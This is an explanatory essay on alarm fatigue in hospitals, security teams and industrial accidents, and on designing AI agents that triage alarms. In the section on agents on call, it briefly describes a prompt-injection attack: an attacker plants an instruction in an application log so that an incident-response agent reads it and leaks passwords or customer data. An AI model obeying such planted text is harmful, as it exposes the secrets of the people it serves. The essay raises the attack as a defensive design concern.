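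An alarm can also be accurate without calling for any action. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* describes a study at a children's hospital in Philadelphia that counted accurate alarms separately from "actionable" ones, which led to action or should have. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms about a patient's condition were accurate but only 12.9% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, the figures were 38.9% and 1.0%. Removing every inaccurate alarm would therefore have raised the actionable share only to about 17% in intensive care and under 3% on the ward.

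Some useless alarms come from a hospital's own choices. In San Francisco, 4,361 of the alarms the nurses examined were for a rhythm that, under treatment guidelines, needs no treatment in hospital. The manufacturer's default for this rhythm was a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to two beeps.

In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* notes that both the Commission and the US Food and Drug Administration have attributed deaths to it, and that the Commission made alarm safety a national goal for 2014. Incident records show that people die after missed alarms, but they are less reliable about why the alarms were missed. In the 2010 case, federal investigators took the nurses' failure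 to recall the alarms as a sign of alarm fatigue. But Giraudet's students also failed to notice sounds, even though they had heard no false alarms.

### Whether false alarms slow the response

The Philadelphia researchers filmed 36 nurses and 40 children with up to six cameras per room. They measured how long a nurse took to enter or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was already there. The table sorts these alarms by how many useless alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

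| Useless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: median response | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, nurses generally responded more slowly when a patient had set off more useless alarms. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed, but the longest waits became much longer. The study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. Nurses may have come late because they distrusted the alarms or because other patients needed help.

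*Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, a larger study at the same hospital by Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, used 551 hours of video. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* reported that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses came fastest when they had only one patient, had less than a year's experience, were early in a shift, had already answered an alarm that needed action, or were responding to a lethal rhythm.

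Slow responses to alarms seem to have several causes. Nurses with only one patient respond faster, which suggests that overload slows the others, and the slowing later in a shift may be ordinary tiredness. New nurses, and nurses who have already had a real alarm, also respond faster. This fits the cry-wolf effect, since new nurses have heard fewer false alarms and a real alarm restores some trust.

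Staff also seem to keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms when alarms are frequent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, collected 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical alarms, for problems such as a loose electrode. Staff confirmed severe alarms on the monitor after a median of 11 seconds and milder ones after 132 seconds. In the researchers' model, an extra 100 alarms an hour adds less than a second to the confirmation time for severe alarms and about 21 seconds for milder ones. These times aren't comparable with the Philadelphia ones, because someone can press a confirmation button without assessing the patient.

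Almost all of the 20 staff interviewed thought that the whole team was responsible for alarms, and one physician described how nurses and doctors could each assume that an alarm was somebody else's problem. An agent that escalates an alarm should probably send it to a named person, with someone else as backup.

### Reducing alarms without missing danger

Many alarms stop by themselves within seconds, so a monitor could wait before making a sound. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 25 lasted ten seconds or more, and 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the guideline's threshold for treatment. All 12 were life-threatening. A 30-second delay would have silenced the other 156, but staff would have learned of these 12 half a minute later. A delay is easier to justify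 for alarms about reduced blood flow to the heart muscle, which doctors diagnose only if the change in the signal lasts a minute. About 91% of those alarms ended sooner.

An alarm that stops before anyone silences it may still have signalled a real problem. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 67% of the unit's less urgent oxygen alarms ended without anyone silencing them, but notes that a nurse might have ended some of these by giving the baby more oxygen. An agent that learned from the alarm log alone could mistake successful treatment for a false alarm.

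Staff can also fit the thresholds to the patient. One San Francisco patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat set off more than 30,000 alarms in six days, equal to about 8% of all the audible alarms in the five units. Half were for the known irregularity, and the other half sounded because the patient's heart rate hovered just above the limit of 130. Drew and colleagues suggest silencing the alarms for the irregularity and raising the heart rate limit to 150. But the monitor would then not sound an alarm if the patient's heart rate rose to 145.

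Johansson and colleagues cite studies in which adjusted thresholds and better skin preparation cut heart alarms by 9% to 50%. These figures don't measure whether any dangers went unnoticed, which a hospital also needs to know. Training may help too. After nurses at one hospital received an alarm manual, the share of alarms they dealt with effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*.

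New technology hasn't solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Another 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, discusses software that learns how each prescriber responds to medication alerts and uses this to suppress some of them. But if doctors have been wrongly ignoring a useful warning, software trained only on their responses will hide it.

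Asking people whether they feel fatigued can also mislead. One hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them.

### Security analysts

Security teams use the same term, often to describe a lack of time. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) apply it to analysts who receive more alerts than they can investigate. They note that most intrusion alerts tend to be false, and that alert fatigue drives staff to leave and makes missed attacks more likely. They don't measure alert volumes or missed attacks, so the evidence for security teams is much thinner than for hospitals.

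A shortage of time can cause misses even if nobody becomes less attentive. Suppose a team of six analysts receives 1,000 alerts a day, each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, and each analyst works eight hours. The team can investigate 288 alerts a day. If they choose at random, an attack that sets off one alert has a 71% chance of escaping investigation, and one that sets off five has an 18% chance.

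Eilertsen and colleagues try to reduce analysts' workload by automating the first stage of an investigation. One language model chooses searches, another summarises the results, and a third classifies the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain, or triggers one more round. This was significantly more accurate than asking the same model for a verdict without the searches, though the test used only two half-hour periods of logs, one with an attack and one without. In Manzey's experiments, workload had a larger effect than the length of each check on how many alarms people ignored. If that holds for analysts, such a tool will help mainly by closing cases correctly, and less by making the remaining ones quicker to check.

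### How an agent could develop the same faults

An agent can run out of time or computing power when too many alarms arrive, even though software doesn't get tired. It can also learn the cry-wolf effect, ignoring alarms because most need no response. On the Philadelphia ward, an agent that dismissed all 11,745 alarms would have been right 99.6% of the time. If it couldn't tell the alarms apart, dismissing them all would minimise its training penalty unless a miss was penalised at least 234 times as heavily as a needless response. With a ratio of 100, which a designer might think cautious, the agent would still never respond.

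The problem is worse if the agent learns the truth only about alarms it checks. Suppose it estimates the chance that a sensor's alarms are real as

(real alarms + 1) ÷ (alarms checked + 2)

and stops checking when the estimate falls below 10%. Nine false alarms at the start bring it down to 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The agent then stops checking, so no later alarm can correct the estimate. Even if 20% of the sensor's alarms are real, the first nine will all be false 13% of the time. Checking a small random sample of the alarms it would otherwise dismiss gives the agent a way to discover the mistake.

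Experience isn't the only cause of wrongful dismissals, since the ALERT-BENCH agents started each alert afresh and still dismissed attacks after empty searches.

An agent's false alarms can also make people respond to fewer of its real ones. Suppose there are 100 real dangers. A strict agent escalates 80 of them along with 20 harmless cases, and a lenient agent escalates 95 along with 285 harmless cases. If people check every alarm, the lenient agent catches more of the dangers. But if they match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true, they will respond to 80% of the strict agent's alarms and 25% of the lenient agent's, and so deal with 64 real dangers in the first case and about 24 in the second.

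### Giving an agent a budget of human attention

One way to limit this burden is to ration the agent's alarms. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test of this idea, a competition for agents that ran a simulated electricity grid. An agent could warn a human operator when it expected to fail, but each warning used one unit of an "attention budget". The budget held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day, so an agent that used all three had to wait 16 hours before it could send another warning.

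A warning earned the most points if it came 35 minutes before a grid failure, and none if it came less than 10 or more than 60 minutes before. A warning that named the wrong part of the grid lost a third of the points. A failure without a useful warning scored −200, and avoiding failure altogether scored 100.

The best agent kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios and gave a useful warning before five of its eight failures. It sent 0.63 warnings a day and rarely ran low on budget. The runner-up sent 0.78 a day and had less than one unit of budget left 10% of the time. In one scenario, it sent its last warning 75 minutes before the grid failed, which was too early to count, and it didn't have enough budget left to send another.

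Marot and colleagues also found that good warnings can be harder to produce for a more capable agent. They tried a simple rule that sent a warning whenever one power line was out and another was overloaded. The rule gave useful warnings before 14 of 24 failures when paired with an agent that took no action, but before only 10 when paired with an agent that actively managed the grid, because it used up the budget on problems that the agent then solved. Simulating the loss of further lines in advance raised these figures to 21 and 13. A warning rule therefore has to predict what the agent will fail to fix, which is harder than detecting that something is wrong.

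The competition represented its operator with a formula, in which a false warning used up as much attention as a true one. The experiments with people suggest that false warnings also weaken the response to later ones, so a more realistic budget would deduct more for them. A hospital would also need to exempt alarms about the most dangerous events or hold some budget in reserve for them, because a fixed limit could stop the agent from raising an alarm about a second emergency on the same day.

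## Accident reports and incident command

In 1994, two refinery operators received 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before an explosion. The agents in the power-grid competition could send about 1.5 warnings a day, so they would need about six months to send that many. Investigators' findings on that alarm flood, and on an earlier one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, explain how people who receive many warnings can overlook the important ones.

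### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped. Without that water, the steam generators carried less heat away from the reactor, so its cooling water grew hotter and the pressure rose. As designed, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the first pump stopped. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

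About 100 alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the control room, told the presidential commission that investigated the accident, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The operators had no way to suppress the unimportant alarms, and the printer that listed them fell more than two and a half hours behind.

The operators couldn't see whether the relief valve was open. A light on the panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the power that opened it, so when the light went out, they assumed that the valve had closed. They also had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that regulates the pressure. But as the reactor lost water, steam bubbles formed inside it and pushed water into the pressurizer, making the level there rise.

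The operators had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. When the pressurizer level rose, one of them cut the flow of emergency cooling water from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The system lost an average of 320 gallons a minute over the first 100 minutes, so the full flow would have more than replaced the loss. The commission concluded that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the emergency cooling pumps on.

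Several signs pointed to the open valve:

| Time | Sign of a leak | How the operators understood it |
|---|---|---|
| First two hours | The drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and a written procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve | The pipe was often near 200°F because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor put the rest down to leftover heat |
| 4:11 | An alarm for high water in the sump, at the bottom of the reactor building | They didn't know where the water came from, and later stopped the sump pumps in case it was radioactive |
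| 4:20 | An unusually high neutron count in the core | They didn't recognise it as a sign of steam bubbles |
| After 5:00 | The main cooling pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam | They feared damage to the pumps and switched them off |

The pipe temperature was the most specific of these signs, but the operators had learned to discount it because the pipe was normally just above 200°F. A reading of 285°F, however, was well outside the usual range. Leftover heat was a reasonable explanation at first, but the pipe would then have cooled, which the operators could have checked with a few readings over the next half hour.

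The operators could also have stopped the leak at once by closing a backup valve, called the block valve. Because this was so quick, the cµ rule would have put it high in the queue even if a stuck valve seemed unlikely. They closed it at 6:22, when the top of the core was already uncovered. One of them testified that they did it because they could think of nothing else to try.

A less important fault had taken up some of their attention. The emergency pumps for the steam generators had started, but closed valves blocked their water. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed. Somebody discovered the problem eight minutes into the accident, and Faust opened the valves. The commission found that the delay made no significant difference to the outcome but added to the confusion. An agent can similarly lose time to an alarm that is real but less important.

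### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Most of the affected units shut down, but the operators tried to keep one running, a cracking unit that turns heavy oil into lighter fuels. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from it and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and the damage came to about £48 million.

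Liquid had been flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. When the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system towards the flare, which burns off unwanted gas. A drum that catches liquid on the way to the flare also filled, and its outlet pipe broke.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the explosion. In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, HSE reported that the control screens gave no overview of the process and that the operators responded less effectively because there were so many alarms. It also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Shutting down would have stopped the flow of liquid and given the operators time to find the blocked outlet.

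The alarm that mattered most was for a high liquid level in the flare drum. It sounded about 25 minutes before the explosion, but the operators did not act on it. The alarm system did little to make it stand out, since 87% of the system's alarms were classed as high priority. In the last eleven minutes, an alarm arrived every 2.4 seconds. If the two operators had split the alarms equally and done nothing else, they would have had less than five seconds for each.

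In both accidents, an indicator showed the wrong valve position, and the operators had no display comparing how much liquid had gone in with how much had come out. After Milford Haven, HSE recommended displays that include this comparison. An agent could make the comparison continuously using flow meters, and a growing mismatch would reveal a leak or a blockage even if every valve indicator looked normal.

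### What accidents leave out

Reports like these can show that a particular failure is possible and how it happened, even if designers had not thought to test for it. Readers can't use them to estimate how often operators miss important alarms, because investigators rarely write at such length about alarm floods that ended well.

An alarm flood at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977 should have been a warning to Three Mile Island. The same kind of valve stuck open, and the operators there also cut the emergency cooling. The core survived because they noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but none had reached Three Mile Island when its valve stuck. Near misses like this are useful to an agent's designer because they are more common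 than disasters.

Investigators can also single out the pipe temperature or the drum level because they already know what went wrong, whereas the operators had to pick it out from all the other alarms. A fair test of an agent would replay every alarm from the incident, including those that turned out not to matter.

### Alarm standards

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required nuclear plant owners to review their control rooms, including the usefulness of their alarm systems. The NRC's *Task I.D* notes that its action plan also stressed the need for guidance on designing control rooms to suit human abilities. In Britain, HSE commissioned a survey of alarm management in the chemical and power industries. The survey was based on site visits and questionnaires, according to Honeywell's *SYNOPSIS* of a 1997 colloquium.

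Two documents now guide most industrial practice. EEMUA 191, which a British association of equipment users first published in 1999, gives benchmarks for how many alarms one operator can handle. In steady operation, fewer than one alarm in ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute very likely to be unacceptable. It has separate benchmarks for the ten minutes after a major upset:

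| Alarms in the first ten minutes | EEMUA's judgement |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable, unless several need a complicated response |
| 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| More than 100 | Excessive, and likely to make the operator give up on the alarm system |

At Milford Haven, the final rate was about 250 alarms in ten minutes for two people. That is about 125 each, which is still above the threshold for the worst band.

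The American standard ISA-18.2, from 2009, defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from the operator. A signal that calls for no action should therefore not be an alarm, which would exclude most of the monitor alarms at the Philadelphia children's hospital. Under the standard, a flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes. It suggests that a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in that state.

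Both documents recommend sorting alarms into a few priority bands, with about 5% in the highest, 15% in the middle and 80% in the lowest. Engineers assign each alarm to a band in advance, based on how bad the consequences would be and how soon the operator must act. If the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had followed this pattern, about 14 would have been in the top band, and the two operators would have had a minute and a half for each. The bands don't account for the probability that an alarm is real or the time it takes to handle, so an agent that has estimates of these should use them to order the alarms within each band.

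Grouping reduces a flood of alarms by showing one cause in place of its many consequences. When a pump stops, the display can show the stopped pump and fold the low-flow and low-pressure alarms underneath it. This resembles keeping a belief about a shared cause, except that engineers write down the links beforehand. Alarms that the known cause doesn't explain are then easier to see. Suppose that a leak follows one reactor shutdown in a hundred. An alarm that goes off after every shutdown leaves the chance of a leak at 1%, but one that goes off in 90% of leaks and after only 1% of other shutdowns raises it to 48%.

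Engineers can also suppress alarms that they expect during a known upset, such as the low-flow alarm of a pump that somebody has switched off on purpose. But suppression can hide a second fault. At Three Mile Island, it would have been sensible to ignore a hot drain pipe for a few minutes after the relief valve opened, but disastrous to ignore it for two hours. A suppression rule therefore needs a time limit, and it should end early if the situation stops matching the known upset.

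The benchmarks rest mostly on industrial experience, not on experiments that compare accident rates under different limits. They count alarms, which is only a rough measure of work. Ten alarms in ten minutes are easy to manage if each takes ten seconds, but impossible if each takes two minutes. A plant can also meet every limit by deleting alarms it needs, so a designer has to measure how often real problems are missed.

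### The Incident Command System

Even with better displays, a team still has to settle who makes the decisions. Shortly after 7 a.m. at Three Mile Island, the station manager, Gary Miller, took charge and gave seven people separate jobs, such as supervising the operators, tracking radiation and keeping in touch with the reactor's supplier. This was sensible, but as much as two-thirds of the core had already been uncovered by 6:48.

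The Incident Command System (ICS) is a way to set up such an organisation at the start. Fire agencies developed it in the decade after they struggled to set priorities during southern California's 1970 wildfires, and the US government made it part of a national system in 2004. One incident commander has overall responsibility, and each person takes orders from only one supervisor. When several agencies share legal responsibility, their leaders agree on a single set of objectives. Without such rules, one agent might restart a server while another is isolating it.

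ICS also limits each supervisor's span of control, or number of direct reports, to between three and seven, with five as the usual target. At five each, a commander can direct 125 crews through 30 intermediate supervisors. But each layer passes up a summary, which can leave out an important detail. A team of agents would have the same weakness, so each supervisor needs a way to send an urgent alarm directly to the top agent.

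Incident commanders follow a fixed order of priorities, which is to save lives, then stabilise the incident, then protect property. This order settles arguments between agencies quickly but, like any sorting by severity, ignores probability. It can also be hard to apply, since containing a fire may save more people than searching the building it is about to reach. Commanders therefore have to judge which tasks protect life.

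An incident commander plans in fixed periods, often of 12 or 24 hours. For each period, the commander sets objectives and assigns crews, and everyone keeps to that plan unless conditions change sharply. This prevents constant replanning, which would leave jobs half finished. An agent dealing with alarms might replan every few minutes, or sooner if an alarm is serious enough.

When command passes to someone else, the outgoing commander briefs the new one, and everyone is told who is in charge and from what time. A handover also brings in somebody who hasn't yet settled on an explanation. At Three Mile Island, according to one account, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the block valve. An agent could imitate this by giving a fresh copy of itself the evidence without the first copy's conclusions, much as AIDA's challenger sees the verdict but not the reasoning.

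### Evidence for incident command

ICS spread because fire services found it useful, and there seem to be no controlled comparisons of similar emergencies with and without it. Jensen and Thompson's review, *The Incident Command System* (2016), found surprisingly little research on ICS, given how widely American emergency services use it.

Sociologists who study disasters have criticised ICS as too rigid. Wenger, Quarantelli and Dynes argued in 1990 that a system designed by fire services fits poorly with the volunteers and relief organisations that do much of the work in a large disaster, because these groups don't take orders from a fire chief. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre examined nine disasters in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006) and concluded that ICS works best when responders already know one another, have trained in the system and face tasks that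 are routine for them.

Defenders reply that the structure is more flexible than it looks on a chart. Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied a large Californian fire department and found that commanders added and removed parts of the organisation as a fire changed, and let whoever had the relevant expertise make decisions, even if that person was junior. These findings come from experienced firefighters, so they are compatible with the critics' view that ICS depends on shared training. Agents built by one company could easily meet that condition, but agents from different companies working alongside hospital staff probably would not.

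### Agents on call

Software companies have adopted incident command to handle failures of their own services, and some now give part of the work to AI agents. The most detailed descriptions come first-hand from companies that sell the technology. Like accident reports, these accounts show what can happen but not how often, though they are likely to over-represent successes.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that the Amazon team behind Kiro, an AI coding tool, uses to investigate its own alarms. A program starts a separate session of the agent for each alarm. The agent looks up the playbook for that kind of alarm, from a set of 107 written playbooks, and searches the logs. It posts a diagnosis that links every claim to the query behind it, and an engineer decides what to do.

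In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because an AI model's answers were stalling halfway through. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the cause to two possibilities, a software bug or a problem with scaling up capacity, and the engineer had to choose between them.

Each alarm gets its own session, so alarms don't have to wait for one another, but the diagnoses queue up for the engineer, who must read them all. The Kiro team reduces this load by having the agents share a record of problems already reported, so that ten agents that detect the same failure file one report. For difficult judgements, the system queries models from three companies and collects more evidence if their answers differ.

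Palcuie, an engineer at Anthropic who keeps the company's Claude models running, is more sceptical. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he calls language models superhuman at gathering evidence but says they can't yet be trusted to respond to incidents by themselves. On New Year's Eve, he asked Claude to investigate a rise in server errors. It found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts. It traced those accounts to a batch of roughly 4,000, created at a steady rate and mostly never used, and concluded that the real problem was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a software bug and stopped there.

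In Palcuie's example of failure, servers use a cache of partly processed text so that they don't have to process it again. When they lose the cache, they have to redo the work, so processing requests roughly double just as errors appear. Claude repeatedly concluded that demand had risen and recommended more servers, even though Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times. Adding a note to its instructions fixed this mistake, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations.

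The graph that Claude saw fits both growing demand and a failed cache, so studying it for longer could not show which was the cause. Checking the number of customers could, because it should rise if demand has grown and stay level if the cache has failed. Before recommending a remedy, an agent should therefore look for evidence that would be different under each of its leading explanations. Palcuie gave his talk early in 2026, and newer models may make this mistake less often.

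Timing can also help an agent find the cause of an alarm. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an evening when about 44 software tests had stopped running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when somebody turned on a feature that morning. A recent change is often the cause of a failure, and reversing it may be a quick way to find out. Palcuie recommends reversing the change where that is easy, then checking whether the errors fall.

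Some companies want agents to take command as well. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that NeuBird makes its agent the incident commander and brings in people when their judgement is needed. NeuBird's president says that some customers were receiving millions of alerts a day, and that the agent can install a security patch within seconds, subject to the customer's approvals. That speed requires approval in advance, because a person can't review a patch in seconds. The article is an interview in which NeuBird describes its own new product, and the outlet was a paid media partner of the event where NeuBird launched the product.

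Limiting an agent to investigation removes many risks but not all. In the Kiro system, 96.9% of the agent's actions only read data, and Somarouthu describes these as safe. But reading can also be dangerous, as Budichenko (2026) explains in conference slides on incident-response agents. An attacker gets an application to write a malicious instruction into its log, and an agent that reads the log during the next incident may obey it and reveal passwords or customer data. A designer can limit the damage by denying the agent access to secrets and restricting where it can send information.

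Budichenko also warns that engineers may approve whatever the agent suggests, which would make leaving the decision to them a weaker safeguard. Palcuie worries that engineers who no longer handle the easy incidents will be unprepared for one that the agent can't solve. The crew at Three Mile Island likewise faced a combination of signs they had never seen in the plant or on a simulator.

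## Which errors are acceptable

With the same detector, a triage policy that responds to fewer false alarms will usually miss more real dangers. Somebody therefore has to decide how many needless responses are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

### The action threshold

Suppose that acting on a real danger saves L units of harm and acting on a false alarm costs c. If an alarm has probability p of being real, acting on it saves pL on average and costs (1 − p)c. The saving is larger if

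p > c ÷ (c + L)

If L is nineteen times c, the agent should act on any alarm that is more than 5% likely to be real. Yamin and colleagues used the same threshold to work out how chatbots weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the threshold's use in medicine to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it.

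Doctors often reason this way without a formula. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very likely. But they want to be almost certain before giving toxic chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a 1980 version of the model that adds a lower threshold. The doctor orders a test if the probability is between the two thresholds.

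L is the harm that acting would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the danger could do. It also has to match the event that p describes. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that doctors can count the same uncertainty twice if they define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent. The same mistake is possible with alarms. Suppose that a failing server stops the infusion pumps a quarter of the time. Restarting it prevents 80% of those stoppages but has a 2% chance of causing one. If p is the chance that the server is failing, the agent should restart it when p is above

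0.02 ÷ (0.8 × 0.25) = 10%

If p is already the chance that the pumps will stop, the threshold is 0.02 ÷ 0.8, or 2.5%. An agent that compared a 5% chance of a stoppage with the 10% threshold would wrongly leave the server alone.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also include a weight for how much the patient minds harm from the treatment compared with harm from the disease. If the hospital considered a stoppage caused by its own agent twice as bad as any other, both thresholds would double.

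### The price of a minute

This calculation treats each alarm as if it were the only one. When others are waiting, the time spent on one alarm also has a cost, whether or not that alarm is real. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* notes that the costs in Pauker and Kassirer's model can include such opportunity costs. If handling an alarm takes t minutes and each minute of delay adds w units of expected harm from the other alarms, the agent should act now only if pL is larger than (1 − p)c + wt. The threshold becomes

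p > (c + wt) ÷ (c + L)

Suppose c is 1 unit, L is 19 and the alarm takes ten minutes to handle. If no other alarms are waiting, the threshold is 5%. It rises to 10% if delaying other alarms causes a loss of 0.1 units a minute, and to 50% if the loss is 0.9 units a minute. Above 1.9 units a minute, the agent should deal with the other alarms first even if it is certain this one is real.

The value of a minute of the agent's time depends on how much harm the waiting alarms are likely to do, so a hundred trivial alarms may hardly change it. An attacker could use many decoys to push the threshold for acting on an alarm above the probability of the real intrusion only if the agent overestimates the danger from the decoys or spends a long time reading them.

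When a busy period temporarily raises the threshold for handling alarms, an agent should usually defer the alarms below it instead of closing them. If the load falls an hour later and the danger can still be prevented, a deferred alarm may be worth handling. An agent that had permanently dismissed it would miss an alarm it could have handled late.

### The surgeons' limits

Hospitals often set limits on error rates rather than a threshold for each decision. Nguyen and colleagues report that the American College of Surgeons suggests acceptable rates of 5% for undertriage of trauma patients and 25% to 35% for overtriage. They add that there is no standard acceptable rate for patients in general.

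According to *A regional trauma system to optimize the pre-hospital triage of trauma patients*, the College counts a severely injured patient (Injury Severity Score above 15) as undertriaged if the patient goes to a level III trauma centre, which offers less specialist care than level I or II. It counts a patient with a lower score as overtriaged if the patient goes to a level I or II centre. The trauma system of the northern French Alps defines undertriage more narrowly, counting a severely injured patient at a level III centre only if the patient dies there or later has to move to a better-equipped centre. Among patients whom rescuers had graded by severity, 17.6% of the severely injured were undertriaged by the College's definition and 8.5% by the local one.

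The limits are uneven because surgeons generally consider a missed severe injury much worse than an unnecessary team call. Trauma centres have even accepted overtriage of about 50% in order to miss almost nobody. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* cites a study in which the death rate was 30% among patients who met one of the College's criteria but did not get a full trauma team, compared with 21% among those who were correctly triaged. The missing team may not explain the whole difference, since overlooked patients may also be older or harder to diagnose. In the German paper's own data, none of the few undertriaged patients died.

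Many hospitals don't meet the limits. In Norway in 2023, 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients (24.0%) arrived without a trauma team to receive them, according to *The Norwegian national trauma registry*. *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* reports overtriage of 81% to 95% at four centres that called out trauma teams for children.

A fixed limit on overtriage can also conflict with the action threshold. Suppose 10% of a group of similar-looking alarms are real. If L is nineteen times c and nothing else is waiting, the agent should respond to every alarm, although 90% of its responses will be needless. To keep needless responses to 35%, the agent would have to respond only if at least 65% of the alarms were real, which makes sense only if a miss is about half as bad as a false alarm.

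### Whether overtriage costs lives

Overtriage mostly wastes money and staff time on an ordinary day, but in a disaster it might cause deaths by delaying care for critical patients. The best-known evidence comes from the American trauma surgeon Erik Frykberg. *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut* (Frykberg and Tepas, 1988) reviewed 220 bombings with 3,357 casualties. In 2002 Frykberg compared overtriage with critical mortality, the share of critically injured survivors who later died, in ten sets of bombing casualties. The table shows six of these sets, with overtriage as a share of the people sent for immediate care.

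| Bombing | Critically injured survivors | Others sent for immediate care | Overtriage | Critical patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guildford, 1974 | 22 | 2 | 8% | 0 (0%) |
| Craigavon, 1970s | 113 | 29 | 20% | 5 (4%) |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 52 | 31 | 37% | 5 (10%) |
| Birmingham, 1974 | 9 | 12 | 57% | 2 (22%) |
| Bologna, 1980 | 48 | 133 | 73.5% | 11 (23%) |
| Beirut, 1983 | 19 | 77 | 80% | 7 (37%) |

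Across all ten, the correlation was 0.92, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Frykberg concluded that overtriage can lead to the deaths of people who could have been saved.

The correlation is striking, but some of the points rest on very few patients. One of four critical patients died at the Old Bailey in London in 1973, and one of three died in a bombing at Cu Chi in Vietnam. The circumstances also differed in ways that could have raised both overtriage and deaths. In Beirut, where the bomb destroyed a US Marine barracks, sniper fire held up the rescue. Six of the seven critical patients who died had waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment. Local medical care was scarce, so rescuers had to evacuate nearly everyone, which counted as overtriage. Isolation could therefore explain both the high overtriage and the deaths.

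Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong (2007), in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, tested the claim with a computer model of a trauma system. They found that critical mortality could rise or fall as overtriage increased, depending on what caused the increase. Overtriage rises when more people with minor injuries arrive and some are wrongly sent for immediate care, which adds to the queue. It also rises when there are fewer critical patients, because the mislabelled people then make up a larger share of those sent for immediate care, but mortality falls because fewer critical patients compete for treatment. In every scenario, the number of critical patients per treatment place mattered more than the overtriage rate.

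An example shows why capacity matters so much. Suppose a hospital can treat ten people at once, each for an hour, and eight critical patients arrive. If staff also label two others as critical, overtriage is 20% and nobody waits. If they label twelve others as critical and can't tell the two groups apart, overtriage is 60% and on average four critical patients wait an hour. With twenty treatment places, nobody would wait in either case.

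Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues (2008), including Frykberg, replied under the same title that "the evidence says 'yes'". They objected that casualties in the model arrive in an orderly sequence, which almost never happens, and that it ties each emergency bay to an operating room although few critical patients need surgery. In the model, each patient is also triaged only once, while real hospitals reassess patients at each stage and catch many mistakes. But they accepted that overtriage has been better tolerated in more recent urban disasters, for unclear reasons. After the 2005 London bombings, at least 35 of the 55 patients given priority were not critically injured, yet only 15% of the critical patients died.

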